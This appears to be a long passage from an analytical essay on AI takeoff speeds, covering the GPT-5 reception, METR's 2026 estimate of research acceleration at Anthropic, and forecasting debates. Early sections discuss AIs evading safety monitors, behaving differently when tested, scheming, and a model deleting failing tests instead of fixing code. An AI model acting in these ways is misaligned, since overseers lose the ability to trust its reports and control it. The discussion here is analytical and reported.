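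The two assume different designs. If six safety measures each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving, and all of them must hold, the chance of success is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or 99.9%. Real measures fall between these cases, and their failures are unlikely to be independent, since an AI clever enough to evade one monitor may be able to evade the others. A slow takeoff gives people time to add measures, but this helps only if they know which designs to trust.

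A different participant explained why AI is harder to test than most machines. Engineers cannot fully reproduce space on the ground, but a satellite doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. An AI may be able to tell whether an opportunity to seize power is real, so good behaviour in tests might not carry over. Shlegeris replied that researchers could first build such tests for weaker AIs, which are less likely to see through them, and learn from how they behave.

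Yudkowsky also pointed out that existing methods were already failing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would sometimes delete tests its code failed instead of fixing the code, and no company had stopped development to solve this. Shlegeris said that people had predicted this kind of cheating for years, so it was a poor example of a surprise that comes only with greater ability. He would expect more surprises if each tenfold increase in computing power kept producing strange behaviour that nobody could find in weaker models afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have discovered is irrelevant if they did not discover it. A gradual takeoff gives companies more chances to learn, but they may not use them.

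Greenblatt tried to estimate how much work AIs could do in a short period. He imagined AIs that surpass the best human experts in research, sincerely try to help, and together do three million years of human labour each year. At fifty times human speed, that would take 60,000 copies. If a fifth of them worked on safety, then in two months 12,000 copies would each do more than eight years of work, and their abilities would improve as they worked. He thought humanity would probably be fine from that point, unless takeoff was very fast or the problem was extremely difficult.

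Greenblatt's opponent replied that the example assumes the hardest part is already solved, since it begins with AIs that people can trust. Greenblatt accepted that the AIs might not be trustworthy, and put the chance that AIs at that level would be scheming at about 40%. His opponent also saw no reason to think that AI would help safety research more than it helped research on making AI stronger.

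Greenblatt hoped for a period of six months to a year or more in which AI could do much of the safety research but was not yet scheming. That is far shorter than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of gradual takeoff, so a takeoff could be sudden by the economic test and still leave the time Greenblatt wants. Yudkowsky thought even ten years would not remove the danger, so his concession about the human range barely changed his conclusion.

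## GPT-5 and the claim that rapid takeoff had been disproved, August 2025

After OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many journalists and officials decided that AI progress was slowing down, barely a month after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He said that people who expected a rapid takeoff had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, and that the opposite was happening.

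### A disappointing release

GPT-5 was a group of models under one name. The forecaster Peter Wildeford explains in *GPT-5* that one model answered everyday questions quickly, another reasoned at length about mathematics, science and software, and a program called a router sent each request to one or the other. About 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, and Wildeford thought these free users gained the most. Their replies came faster and contained fewer invented facts, and they no longer had to know the difference between the models "4o" and "o4".

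Expert users were less impressed. GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a software engineering test, about the same as Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions, and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI. It did set a record on METR's time horizon measure.

At launch, GPT-5's router malfunctioned, and OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning. It restored GPT-4o after users complained that they missed its personality. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

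High expectations probably hurt GPT-5's reception more than its faults did. People expected a model with that name to be far larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI had decided against that. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it made one that was cheap to run (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5*). The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, saw the same steady improvement as in the previous two or three years, and blamed the backlash partly on the decision to call the model 5 instead of something like 4.6.

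Industry leaders were also talking differently about AGI. Altman had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build it. By the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", as Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by late August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

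### Sacks's argument and its supporters

Sacks posted his argument on 9 August, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He based it on three observations: the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another with each new release, and models were specialising in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas the doomers had expected one model to become all-knowing.

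Sacks called this a possible "best case scenario". Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and he thought competition made it harder for a government and a single company to control everyone through AI. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI. Sacks also said that models could not set their own objectives, so people still had to prompt them and check the results. He cautioned that the race could change and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

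The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen liked GPT-5, but thought it counted against the extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian", and found the replies to Sacks unconvincing. The critic Dave Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, likewise wrote that AI's boosters and doomers both believe superhuman machines are about to arrive. This is awkward for accelerationists, because slow progress would make sudden abundance less likely as well as sudden catastrophe.

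Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further than Sacks. He wrote in a post that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*).

The day before GPT-5 came out, the investor Marc Andreessen, a well-known accelerationist, said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six months behind proprietary ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025). In January 2026 he added that once somebody proves a capability is possible, others catch up surprisingly fast, even with far fewer resources (summary on Stellar Moments).

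### Had progress slowed?

Krishnan's claim was about timelines, and Sacks's was about takeoff. Most of the replies were about timelines. Their argument was that critics had compared GPT-5 with the wrong model.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, made this case in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Reviewers had compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had amazed people who were used to much older technology. *New Scientist* did compare whole generations and reported that, on many benchmarks, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the previous one. Its reporter gave Lovely the first two tests in this table as examples.

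| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2020 | March 2023 | August 2025 |
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Scores on both tests are capped at 100%, and GPT-4 already scored too high for any later model to repeat the earlier gain. But on HumanEval, GPT-5 eliminated four fifths of GPT-4's failures, a larger share than the two thirds of GPT-3's failures that GPT-4 had eliminated.

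METR's time horizon has no upper limit. It grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Lovely thought might indicate a relative slowdown. But the second increase took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first, so the doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1.

GPT-5's gains seemed small because earlier models from OpenAI and its rivals had already delivered most of them. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and other companies released many models of their own, whereas there had been only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and little competition. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 but only three above o3. If OpenAI had named o3 GPT-5, as several commentators suggested it should have, press coverage of the same progress would have been different.

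GPT-5 was also in line with existing trends. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at about 150 in August 2025, which matches GPT-5's score. Epoch AI fitted that line afterwards, so Wildeford's forecast, made beforehand, is better evidence. Wildeford's model predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR's figure was well inside that range.

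The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in The New York Times, writing that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam". GPT-5 could not show this decisively, because OpenAI had not scaled the model up much. OpenAI's choice not to do so is still some evidence for his claim. Greenblatt took it to mean that the company expected weaker returns from more pre-training than from more reinforcement learning. Marcus also told Wildeford that they could probably agree on AGI in eight to 15 years, a shorter timeline than readers of the article might have guessed.

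Mowshowitz granted that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. For any longer period, he thought one modest model from one company proved very little. He compared Krishnan's reasoning to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was rising and concluding in 1911 that the warning had been false.

These replies are right about progress, but they don't support sudden takeoff, since a result in line with the trend favours neither view. Showing that GPT-5 was a normal step rebuts the claim that AI had stalled, without settling whether a later step will be abnormal.

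GPT-5 did make one fast scenario look less likely. After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, some people thought companies might scale up reinforcement learning so quickly that AI would leap ahead during 2025. Wildeford wrote that if this were true, GPT-5 should have been a big advance, and it wasn't. He had already been sceptical and kept his median date for AGI at 2033. Greenblatt had taken the scenario more seriously, and he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

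Greenblatt added that full automation before 2028 would now probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. In his view, the smooth progress of 2025 therefore made very early automation less likely, but more likely to be abrupt if it happened.

His near-term forecast proved too cautious. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, they would reach about 11 hours by September 2026 starting from GPT-5's original figure, or 18 hours from METR's revised figure. GPT-6 Astra's horizon that month was about a working week.

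### What clustering rules out

The main published accounts of sudden takeoff did not make the prediction that Sacks's argument depends on, that one company would be far ahead by 2025. Yudkowsky did not forecast how companies would rank before AI crossed his threshold. *AI 2027* put its intelligence explosion in 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo discussed the months leading up to it in the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. In that scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. Lovely, who argued that progress was steady, also doubted that any company would stun the world again as OpenAI had with GPT-4 until someone automated AI research.

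Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains why leads might stay small until takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, so even a slight head start could be decisive. If AI's ability on some measure doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its rival is 19% ahead in ability. If ability starts to double every week, the same three-month lead gives the company 13 doublings before its rival begins, which puts it about 8,000 times ahead. Close scores in a period of yearly doublings are therefore weak evidence of how close scores would be in a period of weekly ones.

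The clustering of the top companies is still some evidence for gradual takeoff, as was rivals' quick copying of reasoning models. Suppose a gradualist gave a 90% chance that these companies would stay within six months of each other until AI automates research, and a believer in sudden takeoff gave 70%. The clustering would then favour gradual takeoff by 1.3 to 1, or about a third of a bit, whereas Sacks treated it as nearly disproving rapid takeoff.

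His second observation, that companies keep overtaking each other, adds less. He was right that this "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off", but it shows only that no company had achieved rapid takeoff by August 2025, and hardly anyone thought one had.

Public rankings may also stop being informative just when they would matter most. Lovely pointed out that a company whose AI could automate research would have a strong incentive to keep it secret and use it to improve its own work. Mowshowitz made a similar point about any exceptional coding model, since selling it would give competitors the use of it. Public models could then remain similar in capability while private ones diverged. In July 2025, OpenAI already had an unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, although Google had matched it.

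AI models were somewhat specialised in 2025. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, recommended Claude Opus 4.1 for questions that needed brief thought, but judged that OpenAI was better at using longer computation to improve answers. These were still general models with different strengths, and each could write code, do mathematics and hold a conversation. In any case, specialisation would not prevent a sudden takeoff, because an intelligence explosion requires AI that is very good at AI research but not necessarily at other tasks, such as poetry. A company that concentrated on programming might build such AI sooner.

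An AI also doesn't need to choose its own objectives for this to happen, because people can give it the objective of building a better AI. Sacks's point that people must keep checking the output is more serious, because checking takes time and could limit how fast research speeds up. That limit depends on how reliable the AI is, and reliability was improving in 2025.

### The reaction in Washington

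The belief that takeoff had become less likely may have affected policy. The Financial Times quoted a think-tank researcher who said the Trump administration was now helping other countries to adopt American AI, probably because of "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off scenario". Lovely noted that Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came shortly after Sacks's post. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-5 had caused any of this. He wrote that Sacks and his colleagues had been pursuing market share for American chips for months, and that the disappointing launch only gave them a new talking point.

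Either way, the episode casts doubt on the hope that a gradual takeoff would give institutions time to adjust. Altman told Congress in 2023 that releasing better models step by step would do this. Transformer agrees that the approach had mostly worked with GPT-4, o1 and o3, but says GPT-5 may have undone much of the benefit. Each small step looked unimpressive compared with the one before, and many people took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had ended. Officials can misread the warning signs of a gradual takeoff even when those signs are public.

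### The gap between companies in 2026

Fifteen months later, the leading companies were still close together. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's composite index (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind both on Epoch AI's index, or about seven months of progress at the reasoning trend's pace, though Google released newer models in November.

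The leading companies also continued to overtake one another. Claude Fable 5.2 had put Anthropic ahead, and OpenAI caught up again within weeks. Models with similar scores still differed in practice. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. Sacks's description of the top of the industry therefore remained accurate for more than a year.

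His optimism about open models is harder to check. He had said they offered 80% to 90% of the capability for 10% to 20% of the cost. Speakers on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast put some models only two or three months behind the American leaders, according to StationLM's *The a16z Show*. But Mowshowitz wrote in December 2026 that American companies' closed models had a "large capabilities lead", without giving a figure.

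These descriptions may conflict less than they appear to, because the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. On Epoch AI's index, a model six months behind the leaders was three points behind at the pace of 2023 and 2024, and is seven points behind at the pace since then. An open model can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. In a fast enough takeoff, a six-month lag would mean a very large gap.

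Sacks did not become more worried. At Davos in January 2026 he warned that a "fit of pessimism" and too many state laws could cost America the AI race (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In September he said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Andreessen's position had also changed little. In April he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast, because a world of eight billion people is messy (a16z 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*).

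By November 2026, however, the clustering of public models had become compatible with accelerating AI research, which Sacks's argument treated as its opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index in the same month that METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If AI research was beginning to accelerate, the scores of released models did not show one company leaving the others behind.

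## AI speeding up AI research as evidence, 2026

Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue measure what AI can do or what customers will pay for it, but the argument about takeoff depends more on how AI affects the speed of its own development. Christiano expected research to speed up in stages, while Yudkowsky expected little to happen below a threshold and explosive growth above it. Measurements of research speed are more direct evidence on this disagreement than test scores, which help only if somebody knows which score matters. In 2021 there was almost nothing to measure. In the autumn of 2026, METR and Google published assessments of research speed at two leading companies, and their conclusions seemed to conflict.

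### When growth feeds on itself

AI that helps with research does not automatically cause an intelligence explosion. Each improvement gives researchers better AI, but they tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next one takes more work. The returns to research measure which effect is stronger. They are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles, where doubling in efficiency means getting the same results from half the computing power.

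If E is the total effort so far and r the returns, efficiency S grows as

S = E^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency, S, then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

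| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

Even when AI does all the work, growth fades if returns are below 1. If they are above 1, growth accelerates until it meets some physical limit.

AI speeds up some parts of research more than others, and the slower parts limit the overall speedup. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and has no effect on the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

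This is why figures about code are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled the researchers' effective output if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree.

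One reader of Kwa's note worked out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, infinitely fast coding can only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase means that the other work is not such a strict bottleneck, that coding was a much smaller part of the job, or that much of the new code is of little value. Another reader favoured something like the last explanation, that people test more ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

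### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by looking at how fast the models improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a team inside the company, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

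METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

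METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably contributed more when it began in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid sharing information that could speed up other AI developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's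 were unsure how to combine it.

Gradualists had argued that the start of an acceleration would be visible, but only a few people whom a company had given access could see this one.

Anthropic's account shows how much difference that access makes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of its report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

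A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed this threshold already, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

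### What a doubling implies about the researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its full version.

AI capability depends on both training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to contribute two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

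Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't increase, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have grown four- to ninefold. Researchers have also been using up easy ideas faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. At that rate, a researcher would do ten days of work in a day, including reading and talking. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

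Earlier self-reports met more skepticism. When Anthropic's employees said that its Mythos model made them four times as productive, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that all their work had really sped up fourfold. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that his timelines would shorten radically if he believed this. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

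Computing power for experiments may account for part of the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, because their ideas need testing. If labour and experiment compute both grow fourfold, progress quadruples, but the same growth in labour alone would multiply it by only 2.1. Tadepalli therefore attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. This need not conflict with METR's finding, which ruled out faster growth in training compute rather than experiment compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra experiments partly from the company's incentives. If he is right, the feedback between AI and research also depends on chip factories and power stations,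 which makes it slower and easier to see.

### Other causes of the acceleration

Part of the rise may be a single jump. Mythos belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first version, Mythos Preview, suggested that unusually high training compute might explain its score, in which case progress could later slow again. METR's finding about compute and the unreleased models are both evidence against this being the full explanation. Mowshowitz grants that the public scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in slope, but says the internal scores rule this out.

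The data could also reflect both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Only the slope is strong evidence about whether research is still running faster, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

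A more serious challenge is that AI companies have doubled their pace before without much help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report. In 2024, reasoning models roughly doubled how fast the top scores on Epoch AI's index rose, but when nostalgebraist separated the companies, the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. This meant that each company had sped up once, rather than the industry's leading edge speeding up twice. Anthropic might simply have begun large-scale training on checkable problems a year later than OpenAI.

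This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, whose earlier models include OpenAI's fast reasoning models. But METR judges that AI explains most of the acceleration *now*, which counts against this explanation, though Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons. A late start on reasoning would raise Anthropic's slope once, and the gain should fade as the method matures, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising the slope.

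### Google DeepMind's different answer

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, with AI automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

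Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI was helping to design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process ran without people.

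The two statements from Google can both be true. If its researchers have used up the easy ideas, they might now progress at only 70% of their old pace on their own, with AI supplying the other 30%. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, even though overall progress had not accelerated. The interview also covered models released after Argon. Releasing four models in five weeks partly reflects product planning, and some of the models differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth of thought.

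Google and METR measured roughly the same thing, whether overall progress had sped up, and both used an index of capabilities, but they studied different companies. METR's estimate also drew on unreleased models, and its baseline began in March 2024, when Anthropic had no reasoning models. A company whose baseline already included the gains from reasoning would find less acceleration for the same current pace. Google also assessed itself, while METR was an outsider with limited access.

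The simplest explanation is that Anthropic really was further along. That would matter for takeoff because Christiano's argument relied on competition to keep leads short. A company that makes two years' progress each year gains a year annually on a rival still moving at the old pace, so its lead keeps growing. But in November the leading companies' released models were still close in capability, so no such lead had yet appeared in public.

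### Mathematics as a preview

For people who expect further acceleration, mathematics is the best example of how fast AI can take over a field of research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel traces the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached Olympiad gold. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though sceptics thought that nobody had seriously tried some of these, or that similar solutions already existed. By the autumn AI had produced hundreds of important results, some on problems that leading researchers had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's AI also took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

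Patel, who had shortened his own forecast that autumn, expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. He thinks AI succeeded there by combining great persistence with ideas from many neighbouring fields, and that the same approach suits AI research. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had recognised the value of attention, its main component, before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

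The companies' own figures suggest that the change has begun. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures measure use rather than progress. If that 26% of Anthropic's work had taken 26% of the researchers' time and AI now did it instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would also have to make people much faster at the work they still lead.

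The philosopher Toby Ord saw a limit to the comparison, because AI was beginning to automate proof but there was very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He adds that the limit matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. His argument is persuasive for incremental improvements, but it does not help much if the decisive advance requires a question nobody has asked, as people who expect a missing ingredient believe.

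A program can check a formal proof, and the proof then stays correct, but AI research offers less certain feedback. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a comment by Cindy Wu, who objected that improving a score is the easy part and that the hard part is turning a vague idea such as intelligence into a score that AI cannot game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

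Loss is easy to check, but most of the skills that Lourie and colleagues examined did not improve smoothly as loss fell. An AI that searches for ways to lower loss could reduce it quickly while making much slower progress on the skills that people need.

Data are another possible obstacle. Patel and the student Jerry Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered text and generated artificial examples, which they can do without experts from other fields. AI could therefore take over much of this work too. This is less clear for later training on medicine or law, where somebody has to know what a good answer looks like.

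The need for experiments is a harder constraint to overcome. An AI working on a proof needs only its own computation, but a new training method has to be tested, sometimes on a large model. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same experiment compute makes research 3.5 times faster, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times faster. Fixed experiment compute also weakens the feedback when AI supplies the labour. Growth is then self-accelerating only when 0.55r is above 1, which requires returns above about 1.8 instead of 1. More efficient software would lower that threshold somewhat by reducing the compute experiments need. The most important unknown here is whether actual returns exceed the threshold. METR's public findings do not settle this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

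In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani put more weight on open-ended tasks, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these and on tasks that can be checked. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change.

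METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so its evidence falls mostly on one side of that chasm. If choosing what to investigate is open-ended, it may be the 20% of the work that AI doesn't speed up in the bottleneck example. That work took a fifth of the time before AI and takes 20 of the 28 days with it, so each further gain elsewhere matters less. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can't edit his videos. He argues that being good at AI research is enough, because better research will produce AI that is better at the rest. The chasm is an obstacle to this only if some AI research is open-ended.

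### One doubling or many

If the pace doubles once and stays there, AI reaches any given level in half the remaining time. Gradualists would see this as the first stage of Christiano's pattern. Believers in sudden takeoff could say that AI was still below the threshold, or, like Byrnes, that faster work on language models is not the decisive research.

Suppose a gradualist gave a 90% chance that AI would speed up research by a modest factor for at least a year before anything more dramatic, and a believer in sudden takeoff gave 60%. If AI caused most of Anthropic's doubling, the observation favours gradual takeoff by 1.5 to 1, or about 0.6 bits. If a late start on reasoning caused it, the ratio is close to 1 to 1.

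A lasting doubling of the rate of progress is more significant than it sounds, because ideas get harder to find. If research effort used to grow by 50% a year, keeping progress at twice the old rate requires effort to grow by 125% a year (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). The number of human researchers will not grow that fast, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new rate. If it stops increasing, progress will slow towards the old rate.

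A speed-up that keeps growing would show that returns are high enough, and bottlenecks weak enough, for AI research to keep accelerating itself. It would count against people who expect automation to stall, but Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected growth to compound eventually. They disagree about how long that takes. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Patel imagines one year bringing as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or about six times the past rate. Either scenario would count as sudden on Christiano's output test.

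Yudkowsky's analogy with a nuclear pile gives a way to compare the possibilities. If each improvement leads on average to k further ones, total progress is 1/(1 − k) times what people would achieve alone. A twofold speed-up means that k is 0.5, and at k = 1 progress grows without limit. The table compares two illustrative paths, one in which the speed-up doubles every year and one in which k rises by 0.1 every three months.

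| Months from now | Speed-up doubles yearly | k rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 15 | 4.8 | No limit |

The second path has no jump in k, and research speeds up visibly before the end, as Christiano expected. But this path still leaves very little time. After six months the two paths differ by about half a point, which is less than the width of METR's confidence interval for the speed-up so far (1.5 to 2.8). METR also averaged over a year of models, so a repeat of its study would be slow to show a recent change. By the time such a study could reliably distinguish the paths, the faster one might be only a few months from its end.

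## Who changed position, and on what evidence

METR published its findings about Anthropic in early November 2026, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had announced shorter timelines. People can change their estimate of when superintelligence will arrive without changing their view of takeoff. They can also concede that a prediction failed but keep the conclusion it supported, or concede nothing and reinterpret the evidence to fit what they already thought.

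Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, explains how people can come to expect AGI years earlier without moving towards sudden takeoff. A decade ago people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even people who worry little about extinction often expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

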